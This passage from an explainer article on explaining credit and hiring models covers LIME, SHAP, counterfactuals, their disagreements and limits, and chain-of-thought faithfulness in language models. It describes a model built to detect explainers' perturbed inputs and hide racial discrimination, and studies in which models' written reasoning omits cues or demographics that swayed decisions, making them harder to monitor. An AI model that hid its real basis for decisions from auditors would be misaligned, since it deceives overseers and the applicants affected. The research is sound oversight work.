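- *Missed payment.* Clearing it adds 15 points and brings the score to 51, so no change to this input alone is enough.

Combinations of changes would also work. If the missed payment were cleared, the applicant would need nine more points, which either an income of 60 thousand or three years and three months at the address would supply.

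### Compared with whom?

SHAP's −16 for the address depends on comparing the applicant with the average of all applicants. According to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), tables of data like the lender's rarely have a neutral reference point.

Under American credit rules, lenders must be able to tell refused applicants the main reasons. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) quotes an official interpretation that suggests two ways of finding them. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who scored at or just above the pass mark.

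Suppose the lender's applicants who barely passed averaged an income of 60 thousand, two years at their address and 0.2 missed payments. Their average score would be 61. The lender could also compare the applicant with the nearest point at which it would have approved them, a suggestion that Nair and colleagues discuss. If that point were the same person with seven years at the address, the comparison would attribute the rejection entirely to time at the address.

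| Compared with | Income | Years at address | Missed payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants (64) | −3 | −16 | −9 | −28 |
| Applicants who barely passed (61) | −9 | −4 | −12 | −25 |
| Same applicant after seven years (60) | 0 | −24 | 0 | −24 |

The lender told this applicant that their short time at their address counted most against them. Under the other official method, the lender would have named the missed payment instead. Both letters would be accurate, and the lender would not have to disclose in either one which comparison it had made. The interpretation also allows a lender to write just "length of residence", without saying that the time was too short.

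The main reason given for refusing an applicant can depend on which other applicants they are compared with. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated credit records and compared each refused applicant with 50 others who had narrowly passed. Replacing a random 50 with the 50 most similar to the applicant changed the leading reason for 32% of refusals. Errors in the fitted model mattered much less. With the comparison group held fixed, the model gave the same leading reason as the true formula about 93% of the time.

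In the paper's most striking case, chosen for its size, the applicant had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of their credit limit. When the applicant was compared with the random group, the overdue account was the main reason and credit use counted slightly in the applicant's favour. Everyone in the more similar group had also fallen behind on a payment, but they were using only 27% of their limits on average, so credit use became the main reason when the applicant was compared with them.

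### Which change is smallest?

Counterfactuals require a way to compare a change in income with a change in years, though they don't require an average applicant. Barocas and colleagues imagine two lenders whose data give different exchange rates between income and years in a job. One treats $5,000 of extra income as equal to one year, and the other $10,000. If the same rates are applied to years at an address, the extra $40,000 the refused applicant would need equals eight years at the first rate, so waiting six years at the address is the smaller change. At the second rate it equals four years, so the advice would be to earn more. Neither rate reflects how hard it would be for this applicant to earn more or stay longer at the address.

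Wachter and colleagues suggested dividing each change by the input's *median absolute deviation*, its typical distance from the median. They tested this on the law school data by asking what changes would give each student an average predicted grade. With a plain squared distance, one student's earlier grade average had to fall from 3.1 to 1.5, while their entrance exam score barely changed. Another student needed a grade average of −1.6, which is impossible. With the new measure, the first student's grade average stayed at 3.1 and their exam score fell from 39 to 34.

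The lender could not apply this measure unchanged. At least 60% of its applicants have no missed payments, so the median and the median absolute deviation are both zero, and the formula would divide by zero. Someone would have to decide how large a change it is to clear a missed payment.

Someone also has to decide which inputs may vary. A missed payment is in the past, and if the lender holds it fixed, the explanation can't offer any combination of changes that includes clearing it. If the lender also holds income fixed, the only advice left is to wait. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, which at least lets applicants choose among them.

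Real actions rarely change one input at a time. As Barocas and colleagues explain, a better-paid job raises an applicant's income but resets their time in the job. The same can happen with an address. Suppose the refused applicant takes a job paying exactly 85 thousand in another city, moves there and reapplies immediately. They would score 20 + 51 + 0 − 15 = 56, and the lender would refuse them again.

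### Attributions and causes

The −16 means that the lender's model gives this applicant 16 points fewer than it would give the same person with five years at the address. It does not mean that staying at an address makes people more likely to repay. People with steady jobs may both move less and repay more. If so, an applicant who stayed at an address only to raise the score would not become a safer borrower. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, warn that most attribution methods support causal conclusions only under assumptions that are rarely stated and even more rarely true.

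In Sudjianto and Burakov's case, the applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, and this long history counted against them when they were compared with the random group. The researchers had deliberately built their simulation so that, among people using much of their credit, a new credit file meant lower risk. The attribution was therefore correct for this model, but it would be a poor guide to lending in general.

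Birthplace does not appear in any of the lender's explanations, because LIME, SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals all return only the model's three inputs. Yet years at the address is a proxy for birthplace. Immigrants lose an average of four points relative to other applicants for each year by which their average time at the address is shorter. An immigrant who receives the attribution sees −16 for the address but cannot tell from it that many other immigrants lost points in the same way.

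Whether SHAP could reveal the proxy depends on how it fills in the missing inputs. The *interventional* version draws stand-in values without regard to the applicant's other details, while the *conditional* version draws them from people who share those details. If the lender had birthplace on file and included it in a conditional analysis, "born abroad" would lower the expected years at the address, and so the expected score. SHAP would then attribute part of the low score to birthplace, even though the model never used it.

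*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) argues that the conditional version rests on a misconception, because attribution should describe what happens when somebody changes the model's inputs. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) also favors the interventional version for explaining a model. In its test on loan data, resetting up to ten of an applicant's inputs to the average, in the order that the attributions suggested, lowered the predicted risk of default much more when the attributions came from the interventional version. That makes it the better choice for explaining a score of 36. But it can only give credit to inputs that the model uses, so it will always give birthplace zero. According to *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), it also misses causes that work through other inputs, because it captures only direct effects.

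A counterfactual explanation may not show that a model used a protected characteristic. Wachter and colleagues' model of law students used race as an input. Its counterfactuals for Black students included changing their race to white, but those for white students never changed race. A white student would therefore have seen no sign that race mattered. Wachter and colleagues warn that the absence of a characteristic from a counterfactual is not evidence that it didn't matter.

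### What each reader can do with the output

| Output | Developer | Auditor | Applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME weights | Spot an input that should not matter | Compare the weights for different kinds of applicant | See which way each input pushes the score |
| SHAP values | Trace a surprising score to its inputs | Average them by group over many applicants | Learn what counted most, if the letter names the comparison |
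| Anchor | Predict and test the outcome for similar cases | Look for rules that should not settle a loan | Recognise a type of case that the lender refuses |
| Counterfactual | Find small changes that flip a decision for no good reason | Check whether changing a protected input flips it | Check the lender's records and see a target |

Developers benefit most from these methods because they can change the model and check it again. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a program that sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The program was right 94% of the time on test data, but LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism category. A developer who sees this can remove the headers. The choice of baseline or distance hardly matters here,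 since any reasonable setting would show the same header words.

An auditor needs explanations for more than one applicant. With SHAP values for thousands of applicants and a record of where they were born, an auditor could find that the address input lowers immigrants' scores more than other applicants' scores. A single explanation supports far weaker conclusions. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that it may reveal nothing about a complex model's other decisions. Auditors also need to know the settings used to produce the explanations. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions, so they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these settings.

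The counterfactual is the most useful of the four for the applicant, partly because it shows which mistakes in the lender's records would matter. If the applicant has lived at the address for seven years and the lender has the wrong date, correcting the date would bring the score to 60. If the lender recorded the missed payment by mistake, correcting that would still leave the applicant nine points short. The SHAP values would point to the same two inputs but wouldn't show that only correcting the date leads to a loan.

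The counterfactual is less dependable as advice about the future. Barocas and colleagues note that lenders routinely retrain their credit models, and that Wachter and colleagues wanted the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise binding the lender even if the model changes. Without such a promise, an applicant who waits six years for the extra 24 points may find that the lender no longer counts years at an address.

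## When post-hoc explanations fail

Anyone who has the lender's formula can check an explanation of the score of 36 by hand. With most models, readers have to trust the explanation method and whoever ran it, and they can be wrong to do so even when the calculations are correct.

### Methods that disagree

LIME and SHAP already disagree about the refused applicant:

| Input | LIME weight | LIME rank | SHAP value | SHAP rank |
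|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.6 | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| Years at address | 4 | 2 | −16 | 1 |
| Missed payments | −15 | 1 | −9 | 2 |

Both sets of numbers are correct because LIME measures rates of change and SHAP measures contributions. But a loan officer who saw only the rankings could not tell the applicant which input mattered most.

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought that the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They were bothered when methods differed on which inputs mattered most, how those inputs ranked, or whether an input raised or lowered the prediction.

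The researchers based two measures on these complaints. *Feature agreement* is the share of the top k inputs that two explanations have in common. *Rank agreement* is the share that also hold the same position in both. For the refused applicant's top two inputs, feature agreement between LIME and SHAP is 1 and rank agreement is 0.

They then compared six explanation methods on four datasets. One dataset held seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants, along with the risk level that COMPAS had assigned. When a neural network made the predictions, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for some defendants, meaning that one method tended to rank highly the inputs that the other ranked low. Disagreement was generally worse on German Credit, a standard set of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 inputs each, and it was severe for news articles, where every word is an input.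 Images were a partial exception, as LIME and SHAP ranked the patches of a picture almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90.

In a follow-up study, data scientists and academic researchers saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which one they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

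Even if the lender keeps to one method, the ranking can change when it retrains its model. Suppose the lender also recorded each applicant's years in their current job, and this figure nearly always matched their years at the address. One model might rely on the job and another on the address, and both would predict repayment equally well. A faithful ranking would then have to differ between the two models, even though almost every applicant would get the same score from both. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no complete ranking can be both faithful and stable. The core of the proof takes four lines, and a computer has checked it.

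*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. The lender would then not have to choose between conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be wrong about what the model is doing.

### A model built to mislead

LIME and SHAP both test a model on altered copies of a real case, and many of these copies do not resemble any real person. For example, if LIME adds random noise to every input, a copy of an applicant might have 1.4 missed payments. A model that can recognise such copies can treat them differently from real people.

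Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a model that did this. The team included Sameer Singh, one of LIME's inventors. Their model had the form

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real case, and ψ(x) otherwise

where f discriminates and ψ does not. They made f as blatant as possible. On records of 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida, it labelled every African-American defendant high risk and everyone else low risk. The harmless ψ used a made-up input unrelated to race. To tell real cases from altered copies, the researchers trained an ordinary classifier on a mixture of the two.

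In one example, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 before the attack. Afterwards, it gave race a weight of zero and the made-up input a weight of 0.42. Across the test cases, the made-up input replaced race as the most important input in every LIME explanation and in 84% of the SHAP explanations. The discrimination was almost unchanged, because the version built to fool LIME made the same prediction as f for every defendant in the test, and the version built to fool SHAP did so for 91%. The attack also worked on German Credit, where f decided by gender alone but the explanations attributed the decisions to loan payments as a share of income.

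SHAP held up somewhat better because of local accuracy, the requirement that its values add up to the gap between the model's output for the case and the average output. This requirement tends to spread the credit over several inputs. When ψ used two made-up inputs, SHAP still ranked race first for about a third of the defendants.

A lender that held applicants' birthplaces could use the same trick. It could refuse everyone born abroad, score the strange copies on income, and send every refused immigrant a letter giving income as the reason. This would be deliberate fraud, and an inspector who read the code might well find it, but someone who had only the letters would not.

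Recent work on detection has had some success. Slack and colleagues had already found that a model built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so an auditor who ran both might notice a suspicious disagreement. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) reproduced the attack on the defendants' records, then multiplied each input's LIME and SHAP values together. The combined score still detected the bias when attackers were better at recognising altered copies. But they tested it only against attacks designed for LIME or SHAP alone, and a real attacker would design one for the combination.

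Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, present a test called AXE that uses real cases instead of altered copies. It takes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and finds the cases closest to the applicant on those inputs alone. It then checks whether the model's decisions on those cases predict its decision on the applicant. If the model decided by race alone but the explanation names a made-up input, the closest cases will be a mixture of races and the prediction will often fail. AXE detected this kind of manipulation every time.

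AXE gives high scores to inputs that predict the model's output, even if the model does not use them. At the invented lender, birthplace might score quite well although it is not in the formula. An auditor looking for discrimination might welcome that, but it makes AXE a poor check on whether an explanation is faithful.

Fairwashing is the manipulation of explanations to make a model look fairer than it is. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), it remains possible in theory even when the model's predictions are public, if the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations and does not inspect the model. AXE's perfect record therefore applies only to known attacks.

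### Choosing a convenient explanation

A lender can mislead people without rigging its model, by choosing among explanations that are all accurate. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as a developer looking for errors in a model, from adversarial ones, such as a lender explaining why it refused a loan. The developer wants the most revealing explanation available, but the lender would prefer one that leaves nothing to dispute, because it knows the applicant may use the explanation against it.

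The bank chooses the explanation method, its settings, the people to compare the applicant with, and the model itself. On the German Credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each individual. On a diabetes dataset, they compared a simple linear model with a *random forest*, which combines many *decision trees* that each reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. The two models performed comparably and agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet the SHAP explanations for the same prediction could be quite different for each model.

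If the hypothetical lender worries that immigrants will complain about its use of addresses, it can compare the refused applicant with people who barely passed. It can then truthfully cite the missed payment in its letter instead of the address.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a lender refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. The lender prefers explanations that change the fewest inputs, so it should tell her that she would have got the loan as a man earning €28,000. To avoid mentioning gender, it switches to a rule that measures the overall distance between the real applicant and the altered one. Under this rule, the best explanation is that she would have got the loan with a permanent job, €1,000 more income and one more year of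 age. Both rules are standard, and an auditor who hears only about the distance rule has no obvious reason to object.

Even an auditor with full access to the lender's procedure would struggle to detect this cherry-picking. Hinns and colleagues found that valid counterfactuals often differ more from one another than cherry-picked ones differ from the rest. They recommend standard, reproducible procedures instead of trying to detect cherry-picking. If the lender had to fix its rule before seeing any results, it could not switch rules afterwards, but it could still choose, from several equally accurate models, the one with the most convenient explanations.

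Bordt and colleagues conclude that an outside examiner should ignore the explanations. To check them, the examiner must be able to run cases through the model, and anyone who can do that can test the model for discrimination directly. This argument is convincing for a regulator but doesn't help a refused applicant, who can't run cases through the model. Applicants could pool their letters and check whether the explanations are consistent with each other, but Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) show in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* that this can take an impractically large number of cases when the model has many inputs.

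A single letter from a self-interested lender can still be useful. If the lender lists a missed payment that the applicant actually made, the applicant can spot the mistake, whatever the lender's reason for mentioning it.

### What an explanation rules out

Now suppose the lender is honest, fixes its method in advance and computes everything exactly. The explanation may still tell the applicant nothing about how the model treats other cases. Günther and colleagues, whose paper dates in its current version from November 2026, give this idea a precise form. They start with F, the set of all the models that the lender might be using, as far as the applicant knows. Once the applicant x₀ learns the score that the real model f gave them, only the models that give the same score remain possible:

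F_predict = { g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) }

Once the applicant also has the explanation E, only the models that would produce the same explanation remain:

F_explain = { g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) and E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀) }

An explanation is *non-trivial* if it rules out at least one model. This condition is easy to meet, because the excluded model might differ from the others only in some irrelevant detail. An *informative* explanation also narrows down the model's predictions about other people. Günther and colleagues define this using a random sample of other cases. The explanation is informative if there is a nonzero probability that some model in F_predict gives the sample a pattern of predictions that no model in F_explain gives it.

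How much LIME's explanation tells the refused applicant depends on what they already know. If they know that the score is a constant plus a weighted sum of the three inputs, they can work out anybody's score from that person's inputs. LIME gives them the weights, which account for 27 + 4 − 15 = 16 of their 36 points, so the constant must be 20.

If the model could be any smooth function, the same weights don't rule out any scores for other people. We can change any model that gives this applicant 36 points, only in a tiny region around the applicant's exact details, so that its slopes there are 0.6, 4 and −15. Its explanation then matches the weights, and its scores for everyone in the sample stay the same.

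Similar arguments apply to the other methods. In the table below, a tree's depth is the largest number of questions on any path through it, and a *Lipschitz* limit caps how fast a model's output can change as its inputs change.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | What makes it informative |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (the slopes at one point, which LIME approximates) | Any differentiable function, or any polynomial | Limits on the slopes and on how fast they change |
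| SHAP, interventional version | A decision tree of any depth | A limit on depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | A decision tree of any depth | A limit on depth, or a precision of exactly 100% |
| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A limit on depth, a Lipschitz limit plus the counterfactual's score, or a guarantee that no closer one exists |

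A counterfactual that is guaranteed to be the closest is informative because everyone nearer to the applicant than that point must get the same decision as the applicant. Practical software searches for some nearby point and cannot guarantee that it is the closest.

The SHAP result is the most surprising because it also covers models that add up a separate tree for each input, where SHAP recovers each input's contribution exactly. But apart from the model's average output, SHAP values depend only on cases that share an exact value with the applicant, and almost no cases do when inputs vary continuously. The proof does not cover the lender's missed payments, because these come in whole numbers and many applicants share a value.

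Collecting more explanations does not help. The negative results hold for any finite number of them, provided that any anchors do not overlap.

This standard is strict because it counts only what the applicant can rule out with certainty. A model could behave sensibly everywhere except in a tiny region around one applicant, but ordinary training seems unlikely to produce such a model. Günther and colleagues leave open what people could learn with high probability from many explanations.

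Experiments on ordinary models are not very reassuring, however. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether someone who has only an input's attribution can tell how the output would respond to a change in that input. Their theorem covers every method that is *complete* and *linear*. Complete means that the method has local accuracy, whatever baseline it uses. Linear means that when a model adds up separate effects, each input's attribution depends on its own effect alone. SHAP has both properties. If the model could be any moderately flexible function, then every test based on such attributions obeys

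specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

*Sensitivity* is the worst-case chance of recognising a behaviour in a model that has it, and *specificity* is the worst-case chance of ruling it out in a model that does not. SHAP cannot guarantee better results than a coin flip, which scores 0.5 on both.

A small change to the invented lender shows why. At present, each extra thousand of income adds 0.6 points. Suppose the lender instead deducted three points from everyone earning less than 50 thousand and otherwise ignored income. The applicant loses three points under either rule compared with someone on the average income of 50 thousand, so SHAP gives income −3 both times. But a raise of two thousand would add 1.2 points under the present rule and nothing under the other.

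The researchers also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used the attributions to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular data, but not dependably.

Their alternative is to run many altered cases through the model. They calculate that, if a Lipschitz limit holds, about 20,000 runs are enough to check ten inputs with no false alarms and a better than 90% chance of detecting a sensitive one. An auditor with access to the model could do this easily.

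### Repairing the explanation

The theorems suggest one remedy, which is to restrict the model. The lender could use a decision tree with at most three questions on any path, which can give at most eight different scores. The lender would also have to disclose this limit, because the explanation is informative only to people who know the limit. Most applicants could do little with that knowledge, but an expert at a consumer organisation could use it.

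A lender that keeps its complicated model could report how stable the model's explanations are. *The Attribution Impossibility* includes a template for disclosing instability, and Sudjianto and Burakov's simulated refusals showed that there could be a lot of it to disclose. Reporting that an explanation is stable is also useful, since Günther and colleagues show that a gradient becomes informative if the recipient knows that it stays much the same for inputs close to the applicant's.

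Developers can also test an explanation method on a model whose workings they already know. Slack and colleagues in effect did this, since they knew that race decided every prediction. Such tests can reveal gross failures, but the right answer is often unclear. For a linear model, researchers commonly treat the weights as the truth and check whether the explanation ranks the inputs the same way. Rawal and colleagues object that the same ranking would be correct for a model with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and for one with weights of 0.5 and 0.3, although the two models rely on their inputs differently. On the lender's formula, LIME would get a perfect score and SHAP would not, even though SHAP's −16 is a correct answer to a different question.

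### Models simple enough to read

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that organisations should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) summarises Rudin's argument that post-hoc explanations are unstable and often unfaithful to the model, and that they offer no formal guarantee of accountability.

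People can read an interpretable model directly. The invented lender could print its formula on the refusal letter, and the applicant could check the 36 points with a calculator. Nobody could hide a second model behind the first, as Slack and colleagues did. The lender would still have some discretion over the inputs, the training records and the comparison behind any "main reason" it gave.

Krishna and colleagues note that complex models such as deep neural networks often achieve higher accuracy, which is the usual objection to using simple ones. The comparisons by Bordt and colleagues suggest that the difference can be small. The linear model and the random forest performed comparably on the diabetes data, and both had similarly low error on a breast cancer dataset. These are small medical datasets, and neither comparison set out to measure how much accuracy a simple model loses. But like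 a lender's records, they are neat tables of facts about people. A lender that says it needs a black box should therefore be able to show how much accuracy it would lose without one.

The argument does not apply to every kind of AI. Leonelli points out that nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree, and that large language models are now part of the infrastructure in many fields.

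An interpretable model can also discriminate. The rule that Slack and colleagues hid was very easy to read. It rated African-Americans high risk and everyone else low risk, and anyone who saw it would object at once. The lender's formula is just as easy to read, but someone could study it closely without learning that the lender approves applicants born abroad two-thirds as often as others.

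## Explanations from language models

Suppose the invented lender replaced its formula with a *large language model*, a program that learns from huge amounts of text how to continue any text it receives. A loan officer could paste in the refused applicant's file, get back the word "refuse" and ask why. The model might write:

> The applicant has lived at the current address for only one year and has missed a payment, which together suggest a higher risk of default.

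This explanation is easier to read than a list of SHAP values, and both facts in it are correct. But the model produced it the same way it produced the word "refuse", by computing a likely continuation one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Nothing in that process ensures that the explanation states what caused the refusal. Lenders often cite short residence and missed payments, so a model could give these reasons even if the applicant's name had been the deciding factor.

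### Before, after and inside

The lender could instead tell the model to work through the application in writing before it decides. Researchers call this written reasoning a *chain of thought*, and developers now train *reasoning models* to write a long one before every answer. Since each new token depends on the text so far, the reasoning can affect the decision. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an early test of this, in which researchers cut the reasoning of Claude models short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same whatever happens to the reasoning, the model was not relying on it.

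Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) note in *Biases in the Blind Spot* that even when a model needs its written reasoning to solve a task, that reasoning may not contain all the information behind the answer.

A justification written after the answer is weaker evidence of how the model decided, because it cannot have influenced the decision. If a loan officer asks the model to justify a rejection in a new conversation, the model has only the applicant's file and the decision to work from. It could justify approving the same applicant just as fluently.

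The remaining evidence is inside the model. Between reading the file and writing an answer, a language model computes a very large number of intermediate values, called *activations*. These values produced the decision, but they are numbers that somebody has to interpret. Interpreting them also requires access to the model itself, which a lender that rents one over the internet usually lacks.

### Testing for missing reasons

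Researchers cannot easily observe whether written reasoning is faithful, so they usually look for inconsistent behaviour, as *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains. In a common test, they insert a cue that should not affect the answer, find the answers it changes, and count how often the reasoning for those answers acknowledges the cue.

The lender could run 200 applications through its model twice, adding "the branch manager would prefer to refuse this one" the second time. If 40 approvals became refusals and the reasoning cited the manager's preference in 10 of them, the rate would be

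10 ÷ 40 = 25%

The other 30 applicants would get reasons that left out what had changed the outcome. The lender would also have to run the unaltered files twice, since some answers may change by chance.

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a language model's written reasoning can omit what swayed its answer. Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, reached a similar conclusion about reasoning models. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* found that reasoning models gave generally more faithful explanations than other models, but not entirely faithful ones.

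No single percentage can sum up how "honest" a model's reasoning is. *Lie to Me* reviews earlier research showing that a model's faithfulness can vary with the task and with the structure of its reasoning. Someone also has to judge whether a passage acknowledges the cue, and a stricter judge will report a lower rate.

Whether a model's reasoning acknowledges a cue also depends on where the cue appears. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested 15 models by placing a preference either in the user's message or in text returned by a software tool, and either stating it outright or implying it. In 12 of the models, the reasoning acknowledged following a preference more often when the user implied it than when the tool's text stated it outright. This is a problem for a lender whose model fetches credit files and bank statements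 by itself, because a stray remark in one of those documents could sway the decision without appearing in the reasons. Giving OpenAI's GPT-OSS models more reasoning effort raised the rate of acknowledgement in all conditions, but differences between the conditions remained.

Written reasoning may also be getting less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

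### An experiment with résumés

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used names to test whether race and sex affect a model's hiring decisions and whether its written reasoning reveals that effect. Names are a less artificial test than inserted hints because they appear on nearly every job application.

Researchers took 120 real résumés from information technology workers, dropped nine very long ones, and made versions of the rest that differed only in the candidate's name, which signalled a Black or White man or woman. A language model decided whether to interview each candidate, either answering just yes or no or giving brief reasoning first. Every prompt also included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short legal reminder to a detailed set of fairness principles. The main results are averages across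 the four instructions.

With simple prompts, the instructions seemed to work, and the gaps were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Results for three commercial models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet, were as follows:

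| Prompt | Answer | Gap in interview rates by race |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Yes or no | Near zero |
| With Meta's company details | Yes or no | 6 to 9 percentage points |
| With Meta's company details | Reasoning first | None measurable |
| With company details and the top 10% rule | Reasoning first | The gap returned |

The gaps favoured Black candidates. In Mistral Small 24B, an open model, the gap grew from 2 points to 11 when the prompt included Meta's details. The gaps by sex followed a similar pattern but were generally smaller, and they favoured women. In one scenario, Claude 4 Sonnet's interview rates were 10 to 11 points higher for Black candidates and for women. Gaps of similar size remained after Karvonen and Marks removed every phrase praising diversity from the text of Meta's culture page.

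They then searched the written reasoning in the conditions with significant gaps for any mention of race or gender, first by keyword and then with GPT-4o as a reader, and found none. For Claude 4 Sonnet, a reasoning model, they examined the 63 résumés on which changing the demographic signal had reversed the decision. The reasoning for these did not mention race or gender either. A rejected candidate could have checked such an explanation line by line against the résumé without finding that the name had influenced the decision.

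Removing names does not solve this problem. When Karvonen and Marks anonymised the résumés and added membership of a college alumni network, models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The college acted as a proxy, as years at address did in the lender example.

The table also shows that asking a model for reasons can change its decision. With Meta's details in the prompt, the models showed a racial gap when they answered in one word but not when they reasoned first. An employer that tests a model in one format therefore can't rely on the results if it uses the model in the other.

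The experiment is a limited guide for real employers because its prompts typically lacked detailed job descriptions and its candidates were only Black or White and male or female. The gaps also varied unpredictably with the wording, so the 11-point gap applies to one prompt and one model and is not an estimate of the gap in actual hiring.

### Newer models

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude Sonnet 4, on the same collection of résumés. They used a language model to read 30 sample applications and propose attributes that might matter, rather than choosing the attributes in advance. Software then produced versions of each application with and without each attribute. They flagged an attribute as an *unverbalised bias* if it shifted decisions significantly in one direction and the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the decisions that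 flipped. Merely repeating the attribute did not count as citing it, but dismissing it as "not a factor" did.

The hidden effects of race and gender again favoured Black and female candidates, mostly by 3 to 5 points. The method also found influences that earlier researchers had not looked for, such as Spanish ability in hiring. However, the models mentioned such influences in their reasoning more often than in the earlier experiment. In one test of race, six of the seven models cited race too often for it to be flagged as hidden. This may be because some of the altered applications stated an attribute outright instead of implying it through a name.

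Their loan test is closer to the example of the invented lender. Claude Sonnet 4 acted as a loan officer on 2,500 synthetic applications, and adding a sentence about belonging to a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 points. The reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. For two applications with identical finances, the reasoning treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other.

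Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, measured hiring gaps by giving 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name sounded Black or White. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points, more than the 1.6 points that a field experiment had found among large American employers. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender. The models had to answer in one word, so the study could not test whether their explanations were faithful.

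The change of direction is probably related to *post-training*, the stage that turns a program for continuing text into a helpful assistant. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026), assistants selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than otherwise identical White ones. They selected disabled candidates 6% less often. Models without post-training showed the same biases, but less strongly. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) found less agreement among models before post-training. Of ten models, five significantly favoured Black candidates, three disfavoured them and two showed no significant effect. In both studies, post-training shifted the models' selections towards Black and female candidates.

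In the newest hiring test, *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) found no statistically significant effect of demographic changes on the scores or ranks that GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol gave to candidates, though it notes that this does not prove the absence of bias. Changing a candidate's demographic details altered GPT-6 Luna's shortlists about as much as rerunning the model on the same CVs did, and altered GPT-6.1 Sol's shortlists less than a rerun did. If a rerun can put a rejected candidate on the shortlist, the rejection was partly due to chance, which a letter listing only the candidate's weak points omits.

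### Editing what the model represents

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias from inside. Language models often represent a concept as a direction among their activations, so that moving along it makes the input look more like one group and less like another. To find the direction for race, they averaged the activations for inputs about White people and for inputs about Black people, took the difference and rescaled it. They did the same for gender. During each hiring decision, they then replaced every activation v with

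v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

where u is the direction, with length 1, v · u is how far the activation lies along it, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If one group averaged 3 along the direction and the other averaged 1, the edit would set everybody to 2. The rest of the activation would stay the same. The edit applied to both characteristics, at every token and in every layer of the model.

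In the four open models Karvonen and Marks tested, the edit usually reduced the gaps to below 1 point and always to below 2.5. They had found the directions using invented scenarios, but the edit also worked on real résumés and when the only clue was a college. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. Average acceptance rates in settings without bias changed by at most 1.8 points.

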